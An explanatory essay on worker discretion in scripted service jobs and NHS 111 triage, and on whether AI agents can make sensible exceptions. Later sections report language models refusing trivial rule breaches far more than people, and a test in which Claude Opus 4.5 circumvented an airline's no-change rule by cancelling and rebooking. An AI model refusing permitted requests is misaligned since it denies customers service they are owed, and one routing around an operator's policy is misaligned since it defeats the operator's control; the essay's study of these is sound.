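# Deployment thresholds when AI replaces scripted frontline service workers

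## How is scripted service work organised, and where does discretion remain?

In scripted service work, the employer prescribes the words, questions or decision steps that a worker uses with the public. Most call-centre staff do this work, as do fast-food order takers, debt collectors and the people who answer many helplines and government enquiry lines. *The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007) surveyed almost 2,500 call centres in 17 countries, and those centres alone employed about 475,000 people.

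Companies are now giving some scripted service conversations to AI systems. The standard a system should meet before it takes over depends partly on what workers do that isn't in the script. Workers have discretion, which is the practical freedom to depart from a script or rule, whether or not the employer has officially granted it. A record of these departures is much harder to obtain than the script itself.

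### From greeting to complaints team

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online shop delivers free on orders over £50. A customer orders a lamp and a set of shelves for £84, but the shelves are out of stock. The shop cancels them, which reduces the order to £38, and the billing system then adds a £6.95 delivery charge. The customer phones the shop.

The worker reads out a greeting, gives a name, and asks for an order number and postcode to check who is calling. The worker then picks "delivery charge" from an on-screen list of reasons for the call and follows a decision tree, a fixed series of questions in which each answer leads to the next. Because the goods dispatched did not come to more than £50, the worker reads out a scripted paragraph telling the caller that the charge is correct and the policy is on the website, and asking if there is anything else today.

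If the customer objects, the worker may be able to offer a goodwill credit, perhaps up to £5 a call, which does not quite cover the charge. A supervisor can approve more. If the supervisor refuses, or the customer wants an apology as well as the money, the case goes to a complaints team. Its members work mostly in writing, have time to read the order history and can reverse the charge in full.

Service managers call these levels tiers. The first tier takes every contact, and higher tiers take the cases it passes on. Passing a case to someone with more skill or authority is called escalation. The upper tiers usually have few staff. Managers made up only 12% of employees in the typical centre that Holman and colleagues surveyed, so very few people may be available to take escalated cases, even where the rules allow escalation freely.

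### Why employers write scripts

Much of the reason is money. By the same survey's figures, labour accounts for about 70% of a call centre's costs in the richer countries, and the typical centre loses a fifth of its staff every year (40% in India). An employer with that turnover wants new recruits on the phones quickly, and a script makes this possible after about 15 days of initial training. Managers reckoned that new workers then needed another eleven or twelve weeks to become proficient, or about 25 weeks in Britain and Ireland. Some of that time must go on learning the software, and some presumably goes on learning parts of the job that nobody has written down.

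Scripts also make answers uniform, which matters more when a company outsources its calls. Subcontractors ran a third of the centres in the survey but employed 56% of the workers, and 48% of subcontractors offered low-discretion jobs, compared with 35% of in-house centres. Scripts help companies comply with the law too. A debt collector in the United States must disclose in the first conversation that the purpose of the call is to collect a debt, and a script is the surest way to get thousands of collectors to do so.

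The remaining reason is control. The classic account is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, a coppersmith turned Marxist writer. Braverman argued that employers separate the conception of work from its execution. Managers collect what skilled workers know, turn it into instructions, and give them to cheaper workers who need only follow them. Redesigning a job to remove the skill from it is called deskilling. The Next Layer's review of the book quotes a phrase Braverman borrowed from an earlier study of scientific management, in which the worker is reduced to an "animated tool of management".

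The call about the shelves fits Braverman's theory rather well, since somebody at head office decided once how to handle delivery charges and drew a decision tree, which the worker on the phone applies forty times a week. The theory is still in use. *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on labour process theory, the school that grew up around Braverman's book, to study call-centre workers whose managers use algorithms to direct them. But the separation of conception from execution has never been complete in service work, because of the customer. If it were complete, an AI system that followed the script as reliably as the worker did would be good enough to take over, because there would be nothing else to replace.

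*Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993), by the sociologist Robin Leidner, studies McDonald's and Combined Insurance, whose agents sold policies door to door. In a passage that appears in Dollars & Sense's *Scripted Talk*, Leidner wrote that McDonald's had made almost every decision about the crew's tasks in advance, and that counter staff served each customer in six prescribed steps. But customers order out of sequence, change their minds and get angry, so a service routine has to manage the customer as well as the worker. Service workers can therefore value scripts for a reason that factory workers would not have. According to Blackwell's synopsis of the book, some McDonald's workers resented their rigid scripts, while others valued them because routines simplified the job and protected them psychologically against unpleasant customers.

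What workers say at the counter also differs from the company's script. Chan and Chandra Sagaran (2019) analysed audio recordings of orders at a fast-food restaurant and found considerable variation in talk that most people assume to be uniform. Workers sometimes drop the script on purpose. Studies discussed in *The Limits of Control in Service Work* (2016) describe them as extremely reluctant to use a script they judge wrong for the conversation. How far they can depart from it depends on what *Dimensions of Job Scripting in Services Organisations* (1991) calls "script intensity", the degree to which a script permits variation and ad-libbing.

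In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky similarly argued that in public services, the decisions police officers, teachers and welfare workers make about individual cases add up to the policy citizens experience, whatever the legislature wrote. Discretion survives in these jobs, he argued, because people's situations are too complicated for the rules to anticipate, and because staff never have enough time and so invent shortcuts for getting through the queue. Those shortcuts may serve the worker better than the client. A caseworker with a paper form could accept an application from a homeless person who had no street address. An online form that rejects every incomplete application removes the caseworker's discretion, whether it would have been used kindly or unkindly. Lipsky also held that the work calls for human judgement that no machine could replace,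 which was close to a truism in 1980 but can now be tested.

Lipsky's officials had legal authority and often professional training. A call-centre worker usually has neither, even in public service. Maximus is a contractor that runs call centres for American public health-insurance programmes. Its workers went on strike in 2022 and 2023, partly over work governed by automated call-flow software, according to Salaam's *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, submitted to the US Senate on behalf of the Communications Workers of America. Lipsky's account therefore can't be applied directly to call centres, and the amount of discretion left there has to be measured.

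### How much discretion workers have

Holman and colleagues asked call centre managers to rate their workers' discretion from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). The average was 2.6, and the survey classed any centre at or below it as having low discretion. About half of the centres in Canada, Ireland, Britain and the United States fell into that group, compared with about 30% in countries with stronger labour institutions, such as Germany and Sweden, and roughly three-quarters in India. Because the cutoff is the survey's own average, these shares are useful for comparing countries but give little indication of how low discretion is. The rating also combines control over the timing of lunch breaks with the freedom to decide how to answer a customer, and only the latter matters much for deployment thresholds.

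Doellgast and O'Brady (2020), in *Making call center jobs better*, analysed survey answers from about 2,100 American call-centre workers, all represented by the Communications Workers of America, in December 2017. A quarter had to use the company's script word for word, another 39% could alter it only slightly, and just under 10% had no script. The workers also reported how much discretion they had over decisions such as adjusting a price, waiving a penalty, extending a deadline or issuing a credit. Little or no discretion was reported by 34%, and significant or complete discretion by 14%, which leaves about half with "some".

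Employers differed widely in how closely workers had to follow a script. At one company, fewer than 8% of workers had to read it word for word and a third had no script; at another, 35% had to read it word for word and a further 44% could change it only slightly. Some of this variation will come from differences in the work, since the companies had different mixes of sales, service and technical support. The sample is also limited, because union officials emailed the survey link, about 5% of the workforce concerned responded, and workers with a union contract may well have more latitude than those without one.

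It is less certain whether workers are gaining or losing discretion. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?* (Gallie, Felstead and colleagues) reports that the share of British employees with high discretion over their tasks fell from 44% in 2012 to 34% in 2024, with a particularly sharp decline in sales, caring and associate professional jobs. The survey interviewed a random sample of people at home, but it covers the whole workforce and cannot isolate call centres. By contrast, *Contact centres report rising morale but AI doubts grow* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a survey of more than 500 contact-centre staff in which Calabrio, a software company, describes a shift away from strict scripts. Calabrio sells to contact-centre managers, so I would not use its description to challenge the British figures.

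### Four things a scripted worker may still do

Even a worker with a word-for-word script may interpret an unclear request, make an exception, escalate a case, or report that the script is wrong. These tasks require different abilities and leave different kinds of evidence, and an AI system could be good at one and very bad at another.

Workers have to interpret the customer's problem before they can start the script. The customer with the cancelled shelves may well open with "you've charged me twice", having seen two amounts on a bank statement. A worker who takes this literally will choose the branch for duplicate payments, find none, and tell the customer so, whereas one who asks what the two amounts were will find the right branch. Even the strictest script leaves workers this discretion, because somebody has to decide which branch the caller belongs on. Training cannot cover every case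 either. Of the workers Doellgast and O'Brady surveyed, 68% got calls at least once a week that their training was not adequate to answer.

An exception is a decision not to apply the rule, or to apply it more gently, in a case the worker has understood perfectly well. The charge on the lamp is correct under the policy, and it is also the shop's own fault. Some exceptions are official, like the £5 allowance. Others are not. A worker with no allowance can record the charge as a system error, which releases a refund and leaves behind a record that looks like any other billing correction. A company that later builds an AI system from its records will learn that billing errors are common, and will not learn that its staff were being reasonable. (Or being soft, or doing favours for friends. Whether discretion makes service better or worse on the whole is a separate matter, with evidence on both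 sides.)

Escalating a case takes less authority than making an exception, but it takes a different kind of judgement. The worker has to notice that the case lies beyond their own powers or competence, and then find somebody who is free. Sometimes the customer demands it. In the American survey, 70% of workers had had customers insist on a supervisor at least a few times in the previous four weeks. At the average of 33 calls a day, a few such demands would be well under one call in a hundred, though some workers will have had many more. Cases are harder when the customer does not ask, because they do not know that anyone could help or are confused or frightened. Passing a case on can also go wrong. Some 82% of workers said that customers often or frequently expressed frustration at being transferred between departments.

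Reporting a bad script is different because the benefit goes to other people. The question in the decision tree is about the value of the goods dispatched, when it should be about the value of the goods ordered. If a worker waives one customer's £6.95, the next caller still gets the same question, whereas telling a team leader might get it changed for everybody. Employers do not make this easy. Holman and colleagues found that almost 80% of centres had problem-solving groups, where staff and supervisors discuss how the work is going, but only a small proportion of workers took part in them.

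Workers can be penalised for following a wrong script as well as for departing from it. According to Salaam, union members complained that scripts enforced by AI monitoring tools often advised wrong solutions, some of them against company policy, and that workers could face discipline for following the prompts. This testimony comes from a union that wants limits on such tools, and it includes no count of cases, but it is specific and plausible. Workers interviewed for Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* also recalled times when they judged the AI's recommendation to be incorrect, and those whose employers let them act on that judgement felt more control over the quality of the service. Fear can keep workers from reporting wrong recommendations. Sean O'Brady, who co-wrote the American survey, told Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, that managers in workplaces without protections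 and with a culture of fear do not get this information.

### What managers count

Call centres track many measures, but few bear directly on those four activities. The usual ones, as in the *Global Contact Centre Benchmarking Report 2007* (2007), include customer satisfaction, the share of problems solved at the first contact, the share of callers who hang up before anyone answers, and the speed of answer.

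Handling time is the average length of a contact, normally including the time the worker spends writing up notes afterwards. It was 190 seconds in the typical centre that Holman and colleagues surveyed. It is useful for planning how many people to put on a shift but a poor way to judge them, since a worker who spends an extra four minutes looking into a cancelled order for shelves scores worse than one who reads out the policy. Customer ratings only partly correct for this. Many customers never answer the survey, and those who do may be rating the outcome, which favours a worker who gives a refund the company should not have given over one who correctly refuses it.

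Repeat contact means a customer coming back about the same problem within a set time, often a week or so. Managers use it as a sign that the first contact did not solve the problem, but it doesn't count customers who give up instead of coming back.

The containment rate is the most important measure when a machine answers first. It is the share of contacts that an automated system finishes without a human, whether or not the problem was solved. The idea predates language models. In 2007, 40% of mass-market call centres already used automated phone menus, and every caller who hung up without reaching a person saved the company money, whatever the reason.

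A system's containment rate can be much higher than the share of problems it resolves. Suppose an automated system takes 1,000 contacts and finishes 700 of them, a containment rate of 70%. Of those 700 customers, 150 call back within the week about the same problem, and another 50 give up and pay a charge they did not owe. The system has solved at most 500 problems. The company can easily count the 700 and can find the 150 by matching its records, but it can't tell the 50 from satisfied customers. The 300 contacts that went to a person lower the containment rate, even where the customer needed a person. A company can also raise the rate without improving anything by hiding the option to reach a person, and O'Brady told Isaacs that companies are making it harder for customers to reach a live representative.

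### How an AI agent does the job

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that converses with the customer and can act on their account, for example by issuing a refund. An assistant tool, by contrast, suggests replies that a human worker can ignore. On the phone, software usually turns the caller's speech into text first. The model receives that text along with the company's written instructions, which replace the script, and any relevant passages from its policies. It then generates either a reply to the customer or a request for another program to do something, such as look up an order, credit £6.95 or transfer the call to a person. The company's ordinary software carries out the request if it falls within limits the company has set, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the conversation ends. Unlike an old phone menu, which could follow only predefined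 branches, a language model can respond to "you've charged me twice" by asking what the two amounts were. A specialist quoted in Communications of the ACM names password resets, account balances and appointments as the easy contacts to hand over. A query about a delivery charge seems equally easy until the customer mentions the shelves. The AI agent can then waive the charge only if it has access to a refund function with a high enough limit, and it can escalate only if there is a transfer route and someone to take the call. Head office will learn that the decision tree asks the wrong question only if the company has also built a way for the system to flag the problem and assigned someone to read the flags.

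## Does workers' discretion make the service better or worse?

Letting workers depart from the script can help or harm customers. A worker may catch a problem that nobody at head office foresaw, but may also misjudge it, or take trouble over one caller and not the next. Shops and phone companies rarely find out whether departing from the script helped. Health services sometimes can, because hospitals record who arrives the following day. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from NHS 111, the telephone line for people in England who need medical help soon but do not seem to be in immediate danger.

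Most people who answer 111 calls have no clinical training. They read out questions from a program called NHS Pathways, which works like the decision tree for the delivery charge but ends in a recommendation about how soon the patient needs care and from whom. Health services call this triage.

### The death of William Mead

In December 2014 Melissa Mead rang 111 about her 12-month-old son William, who had a long-lasting chest infection. She later said in a radio interview, reported by The Independent, that the service had classed his condition as non-urgent and promised a call back within six hours. A doctor rang after three hours. By the next morning William had died of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection.

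NHS England, which oversees the health service, published its investigation into William's death in January 2016. The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told MPs that the investigators had found four areas in which local services missed an opportunity, and that William would probably have survived if staff had acted differently at those points (Hansard, 2016). One was the 111 call. Training taught advisers not to deviate from their script, and the investigators wanted it also to teach them when to probe further, how to recognise a complex call and when to bring in a clinician earlier.

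The investigators also criticised the program. *NHS 111 'not sensitive enough' to pick up potentially fatal conditions*, from Pulse, a news site for family doctors, quotes their finding that NHS Pathways had "limited sensitivity to red flags relating to sepsis". They wrote that structured questions do not easily pick up the subtle changes in a child who is getting worse. For example, the program did not cover a fall in temperature from very high to low, a sign that a parent could easily take for good news. The investigators also thought that a medically trained person would have recognised William's cries in the background as a reason for concern. The handler could presumably hear the cries too, but had not been trained to interpret them and had no question about them on the screen.

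This is strong evidence that a script can miss something a skilled listener would catch, but weaker evidence that the handler needed only permission to leave the script. William had seen GPs six times in the preceding months. The doctor who rang back that night could ask anything, and decided that a child who was sleeping peacefully could wait until morning. That doctor could not see William's records, which would have shown how often his parents had already sought help. The investigators also knew the outcome, so any judgement about what a clinician would "probably" have noticed benefits from hindsight.

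The health service responded by changing both the script and how much discretion workers had. NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016) describes a new question about whether a baby or toddler is severely ill with cold hands or feet. Under another new rule, if a caller reports that a child under one is cool, cold or clammy, the software can no longer recommend anything less urgent than an emergency department within the hour. The regional ambulance service trained its call advisers in probing questions, and the national programme widened the range of calls that handlers should pass to a clinician.

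Every 111 site uses the same program, so a new rule affects more calls than any one handler could. But it arrived 17 months after William died, and it has limits too. The rule for cold and clammy children covers only those under one, and William had already turned one. Gisela Stuart, the former minister who set up NHS 111's nurse-led predecessor, told the Commons that an early meningitis case there had also led to a review of the algorithms, and that reviewing them again would not be enough.

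### What handlers do with the software

Emergency call handlers departed from their triage software long before anyone told them to. *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* draws on nearly 500 hours of observation in three services between 2008 and 2010, when the software was new to them. In the ambulance control room, handlers had 12 days' training on the system and needed no clinical background. Managers introduced extensive checks on calls, but in practice let handlers rephrase questions and use some of their own knowledge.

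The software's developers tried to build unusual cases into the program, but this was ineffective, so managers put nurses and paramedics in the room to help. At a second site, the software recommended an ambulance within 19 minutes for a patient who refused one. The handler called over the clinical supervisor, left the program early and booked the patient an appointment at a primary care centre for 6.50 that evening. A rigid system would have sent an ambulance to someone who did not want it or ended the call with nothing agreed.

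Another override is harder to judge. A handler sent an ambulance to an elderly woman although the software did not call for one. The woman was anxious, had difficulty hearing and speaking, and had already dealt with two services. She would have had to explain herself to a third. "Sometimes you let your heart rule your head," the handler said, adding that she hadn't done an override recently. The decision was kind and perhaps sensible, but the observers could not say who else might have needed that ambulance.

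*Risk work in NHS 111* (2017) reports much the same from 356 hours at five 111 sites in 2011 and 2012. Handlers used interpretation, judgement and flexibility to make the program work, and they also passed some of the risk to clinicians and callers. Both studies show that discretion is a routine part of running a scripted service, but neither measured whether it improved outcomes for patients.

### When clinicians join the call

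Records of what patients did after the call come closer to answering this question. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017. A clinician, usually a nurse or paramedic, took part in about a quarter of them. Clinicians use the same program as other call handlers but may depart from its recommendation.

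Handlers working alone advised care at home in fewer than 1% of calls, compared with 31% when a clinician joined. Clinicians also sent ambulances less than half as often (2.4% of calls against 5.3%). Lewis and colleagues found no sign that more of the children clinicians kept at home ended up in hospital, as would be expected if clinicians were simply more relaxed. Among families advised to stay at home, the odds of going to an emergency department within 48 hours were 36% lower if the advice came from a clinician. The odds of entering hospital by another route within a week were about 30% lower, though that estimate is imprecise. When clinicians did send a child to an emergency department, the hospital was somewhat more likely to admit the child, which suggests that clinicians were picking out the sicker ones.

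These calls were not assigned at random. Handlers pass on cases that are complex or need a clinical opinion, so the two groups of children may have differed in ways the records do not show. A call that reaches a clinician also gets a second look, which might help no matter who gives it. Clinicians have more training than handlers as well as more discretion. The comparison therefore supports discretion for people trained to use it, but gives little reason to expect the same benefit from loosening the script for a handler with a few weeks' training.

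### How much depends on who answers

Some of the best evidence against discretion also comes from this service. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) followed 98,946 calls that were triaged twice, first by a non-clinician using NHS Pathways and then by a clinician, typically a nurse, using different software.

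The non-clinicians rated 70,428 of these patients as needing care within two hours, and 9.2% of that group went into hospital within a day. The clinicians gave the same rating to only 19,984 patients, of whom 18.0% went into hospital. They raised far fewer false alarms, then, but they also missed more. Emergency departments classed about 3,000 of the patients who arrived as needing immediate or very urgent care. The non-clinicians had rated 52.5% of these as needing care within an hour, and the clinicians 23.2%. (The comparison flatters the first step, because the calls came from those it had already passed on for urgent care. Most patients whom it wrongly reassured would not appear.)

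The clinicians also differed greatly from one another. Clinicians had judged that 18.6% of the patients who went into hospital within a day could wait more than six hours. Sexton and colleagues compared the 253 clinicians after allowing for the patient's age, sex, symptoms and deprivation and for the time and length of the call. The odds of this judgement differed about 16-fold between the two ends of the middle 95% of clinicians. The odds at one of the three services were more than five times those at another. They were also about 70% higher for calls between midnight and six in the morning.

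Some of these assessments will have been reasonable, since 63% of the patients concerned left hospital within a day of admission. But reasonable disagreement is unlikely to explain a 16-fold range. Patients were treated unequally depending on who happened to pick up their case, which a patient can neither know nor challenge. The patient's sex, age and deprivation made no detectable difference to the odds, though the analysis did not include ethnicity.

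A system that gives the same answer at any hour would remove this variation. It would also repeat any mistake in every similar case, as NHS Pathways did with sepsis.

### Managers who overrule a test

When a worker overrules a recommendation, the record usually doesn't show whether the worker had information the system lacked or was biased or mistaken. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a way to tell which is more common. They studied 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was very high, with the median worker staying 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

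The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. The test's provider had chosen the questions by comparing applicants' answers with how they later performed. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The test reached different locations at different times, so the economists could compare workers hired with and without it. They found that the test lengthened the average time workers stayed in the job by about a quarter.

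They then described the manager's choice with a simple model, in which the manager's payoff from hiring an applicant is

U = (1 − k)a + kb.

The term *a* is the applicant's actual value to the company, and *b* is everything else that sways the manager, such as shared interests or misplaced confidence in an interview. The manager gives *b* a weight of *k*, which is between 0 and 1. The manager also gets a private, imperfect impression of *a* from meeting the applicant. Managers whose impressions are accurate will often overrule the test, and so will managers with a high *k*. The first group should end up with better workers than the test alone would have chosen, and the second group with worse.

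To count exceptions fairly, the economists counted, for each applicant hired, the better-rated applicants who were passed over. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool. Suppose four greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was hired ahead of three greens, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made eight, so the exception rate is three-eighths.

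Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, the average exception rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time, even in comparisons between managers at the same location. A company whose managers were all at the 10th percentile of exception rates could expect its workers to stay about 15% longer than one whose managers were all at the 90th. In some pools, the company later hired applicants whom a manager had first passed over. Green applicants hired this way stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, and the latter estimate is uncertain. Where the companies had measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions showed no gain.

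The records did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all went elsewhere could look like one who had ignored them. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. The result is also an average, and Hoffman and colleagues accept that some managers may have had valuable information that a ban on exceptions would waste.

Choosing staff is a different job from answering customers, but the managers, like first-tier workers, had little chance to learn from their mistakes. They generally did not supervise the people they hired, and a worker who waives a delivery charge seldom learns whether the customer deserved it. The larger difference is that the hiring test had a record of predicting the outcome the companies cared about. Most service scripts have no such record, so a worker who overrules one presumes much less than a manager who overruled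 the test.

### Where the discretion goes

Automation may also change who holds discretion in a service without much changing how much there is. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers were turning street-level bureaucracies into system-level ones. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official weighs each case, and the people who design the software decide in advance which facts count and where the cut-offs fall. Whoever decided that the online benefits form would require a street address made that decision for every homeless applicant. The rule about cold and clammy babies was also decided in advance for every case, though for a better reason.

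Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an organisation, and that frontline staff can keep or even gain some. In the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, software took over routine eligibility assessments for social assistance, which left caseworkers more time for clients. In Malmö, similar tools freed time for more frequent follow-up meetings. Caseworkers in both places still made the final decision when the data were inconsistent or the case called for professional judgement, and they helped design the automation. Danish job-placement staff could reject the software's predictions of who would stay unemployed.

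These examples count against the idea that frontline discretion must vanish, but they are a weak test of it because Goldsmith and Yang selected them to illustrate AI that supports human judgement, and each one keeps a caseworker. Their other cases are less encouraging. In Swiss employment offices, employability scores nudged caseworkers towards the easier clients. The caseworkers still made the choice, but the designers had influenced which options looked good to them. Among Brazil's environmental police, digital dashboards and location data let commanders monitor officers in the field much more closely, which increased the commanders' discretion.

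Bovens and Zouridis's account fits an AI customer service agent better than it fits the Swedish software, because no worker remains in the conversation to disagree. But their account describes systems that follow fixed rules. A language model is not confined to branches that a designer has chosen, so part of the discretion no longer belongs to anyone. Designers still hold the more consequential part, because they set the refund limit and decide how customers reach a person.

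Using a single system may also remove the differences between a service's workers. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's argument that public services benefit from employing people with different moral outlooks, who correct and complement one another and sometimes question their instructions. They worry that AI could reduce that variety. Their argument is conceptual, and the triage figures complicate it. A caller normally gets one worker, so variety doesn't help a patient who gets the wrong one. It does help when a second person reviews the case, or when one worker's objection changes the rule for everybody.

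### Noticing danger and granting favours

The evidence most favours discretion that brings more information or skill into a case. A handler can ask an extra question about a crying child, or fetch a nurse, without overruling anyone. Somebody better qualified can check the handler's suspicion within minutes, and if it was wrong, the main loss is time. The Mead investigators recommended this kind of discretion, and the results for clinicians who joined calls about children also support it. The time does add up, however. Non-clinicians gave three and a half times as many patients a two-hour rating as clinicians did, and a service that encourages every doubtful worker to escalate needs enough people to receive the calls.

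Closing a case on one's own impression is riskier, because nobody looks at it again. The doctor who let William sleep was using discretion, as were the clinicians whose patients were in hospital a day later. For decisions like these, the evidence favours training, access to records and a second check over discretion alone.

Favours have the weakest support. The hiring managers who most often preferred their own choice got worse results for their employers, and a favour to one person can harm another who never hears of it, as with the ambulance. These are reasons to limit favours separately from warnings, but not to forbid every exception. Refunding £6.95 to the customer with the missing shelves takes nothing from the next caller, and that customer has a better claim to the money than the word "favour" implies.

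In practice, workers often use the same override for both. The handler who sent the ambulance used the override that another might use on hearing something alarming in a patient's breathing, so an employer who removes it to prevent the first use will also prevent the second. Hoffman and colleagues mention a middle course, capping the number of exceptions a manager may make. The ambulance handler, who thought she was due an override, seems to have limited her own overrides in a similar way. A cap makes sense for refunds and kindnesses, but a worker who has used up the month's allowance should still be able to fetch the nurse.

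## Can AI agents make sensible exceptions to the rules?

A worker who refunds the £6.95 delivery charge has to know the policy, see that it gives a bad result in this case, and judge that the company would rather lose the money than the customer. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) tested whether language models make such decisions the way people do. The models refused to make exceptions far more often than people did, even when the breach of the rule was trivial.

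### Flour at $10.01

The researchers wrote ten short scenarios, each with a rule and a reason to break it. In one, a friend who is baking a birthday cake asks a shopper to buy flour for no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs more than that. Other scenarios involved an airline agent, a loan officer, a pizza chain and a welfare counsellor. Each scenario had six versions, which varied how far the rule would have to be broken. The price of the flour, for example, ranged from $10.01 to $25.

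In December 2024, 303 US adults took an online survey in which they saw one randomly chosen version of each scenario, answered yes or no, and then gave a reason. The researchers put the same 60 versions to 13 models: OpenAI's o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini; Meta's Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite; and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. They then compared refusal rates, the share of answers that turned down the request.

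Most people (92.3%) bought the flour at $10.01, but the models generally did not. People also took into account how far a request exceeded the limit. When asked to deliver a pizza 15 miles beyond the chain's limit, 90.6% refused, but 59.6% agreed when the address was a hundredth of a mile beyond it. The models mostly refused in both cases. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Claude models in all but two, Llama models in all but five and Gemini models in all but twelve.

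The scenario closest to frontline service concerns a shirt company that accepts returns only in original condition. A customer's shirt was already torn when it arrived. Most people (72.7%) would have processed the return, while o1 refused because the shirt was not in its original condition. Accepting the return is arguably not an exception, since the company delivered the shirt torn. Some of the models' rigidity may therefore come from reading rules too literally rather than from unwillingness to bend them.

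The human answers are a useful comparison, but they don't establish which decisions were correct. The participants were not service workers and had nothing to lose by saying yes, and DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals might keep closer to policy. The hiring managers who overruled their test most often were also being flexible, and their employers did worse as a result. The yes-or-no format also left out the option of asking a supervisor first, as a first-tier worker might. Even with these limits, refusing the flour over one cent does not look sensible.

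### Prompts and training

DiSorbo and colleagues then tried to make the models more flexible. They first told several of them to reason within an ethical framework, such as consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, or virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person acting. This made little difference. GPT-4o still refused to buy the flour and changed only its justification. Under consequentialism it cited the risk that the friend might be upset, and under virtue ethics it called the extra cent "a minor breach of integrity".

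Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, slightly narrowed the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates and people's, from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

Supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on example answers, worked much better. The researchers trained some models on people's yes-or-no answers alone and others on the answers with explanations, which together averaged about 18 words. They also took models trained on one scenario and tested them on the others. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

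| Model | No fine-tuning | Yes or no only | With explanations | With explanations, on unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o needed only 50 explanations per scenario to improve this much, but OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for half of the scenarios, so GPT-4o's results are based on fewer scenarios. The explanations helped GPT-4o a great deal, but Gemini did slightly better without them, perhaps because it had all 303 people's answers to learn from. The trained models' refusals rose and fell with the size of the breach much as people's did, so the models had not simply learned to say yes more often.

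However, matching people's refusal rate is a strange target for a service. A system that refused a random 27.3% of customers with identical torn shirts would match the human rate but treat more than a quarter of those customers unfairly. With the randomness in their answers turned off, the fine-tuned models generally gave the same decision every time they saw a given request, which is better for customers even if it matches people less closely.

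Writing a better prompt takes less work than fine-tuning. In *From Literal to Liberal*, Khan (2025) prompted GPT-4o to separate the user's purpose from the rule, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, compare the results of keeping and breaking it, and then decide what to do. GPT-4o chose the answer Khan considered right in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 under a plain prompt and 15 when told to think step by step. The improvement over the plain prompt is only three scenarios, and Khan wrote both the scenarios and the answers. In the one miss, GPT-4o refused to disable a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance, and Khan later came to see the refusal as the safer choice.

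### Newer models and vaguer rules

All 13 models in the exceptions study date from 2025 or earlier, and later tests suggest newer ones are not simply rigid. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's account of how that model handled a simulated airline whose basic economy tickets did not allow changes. Claude found it could get around the rule by cancelling the ticket and booking another, or by upgrading the passenger to a cabin that allowed changes. Anthropic thought empathy for customers in difficulty appeared to drive this. The test marked it wrong because the correct answer was to refuse. The behaviour stopped once the policy stated that it was meant to prevent every route to a change.

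This is much like the worker who records a delivery charge as a system error, since both follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. It also suggests that companies should tell an AI agent what each rule is for, which many scripts leave out.

Real policies are often vague. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return requests around phrases in Amazon's return policy such as "unused condition", each with more than one defensible outcome. They paired each request with ten simulated customers and gave all 400 cases to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases. When the researchers ran a sample of cases three times, a model's outcomes matched between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model.

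Human annotators also disagreed about these requests, so disagreement alone does not prove that the models were wrong. But it gives less reason to expect that a single system would remove the kind of variation seen among the 111 clinicians. These models could give the same customer a different answer on another day. Part of the cause is a setting that adds randomness to a model's replies, and a company can turn that setting down.

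### Complaints with missing facts

In the exceptions study, the model was given all the relevant information at the start, but a real customer may begin with "your service is a disgrace". *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) simulated such conversations with 2,500 cases based on real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery companies. A language model plays the customer. It has the whole story but opens with only part of it, and what it reveals next depends on how the AI agent responds. The agent can offer goodwill payments, and the conversation ends when the customer accepts a resolution or gives up.

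GPT-5 then scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on each of three kinds of justice drawn from research on how companies recover from service failures. Interactional justice concerns how the agent treated the customer, procedural justice concerns how well it conducted the process, and distributive justice concerns whether the outcome suited the failure and the harm it caused. An agent that curtly refunded the customer with the missing shelves would score well on distributive justice and badly on interactional justice. The overall score is the average of the three.

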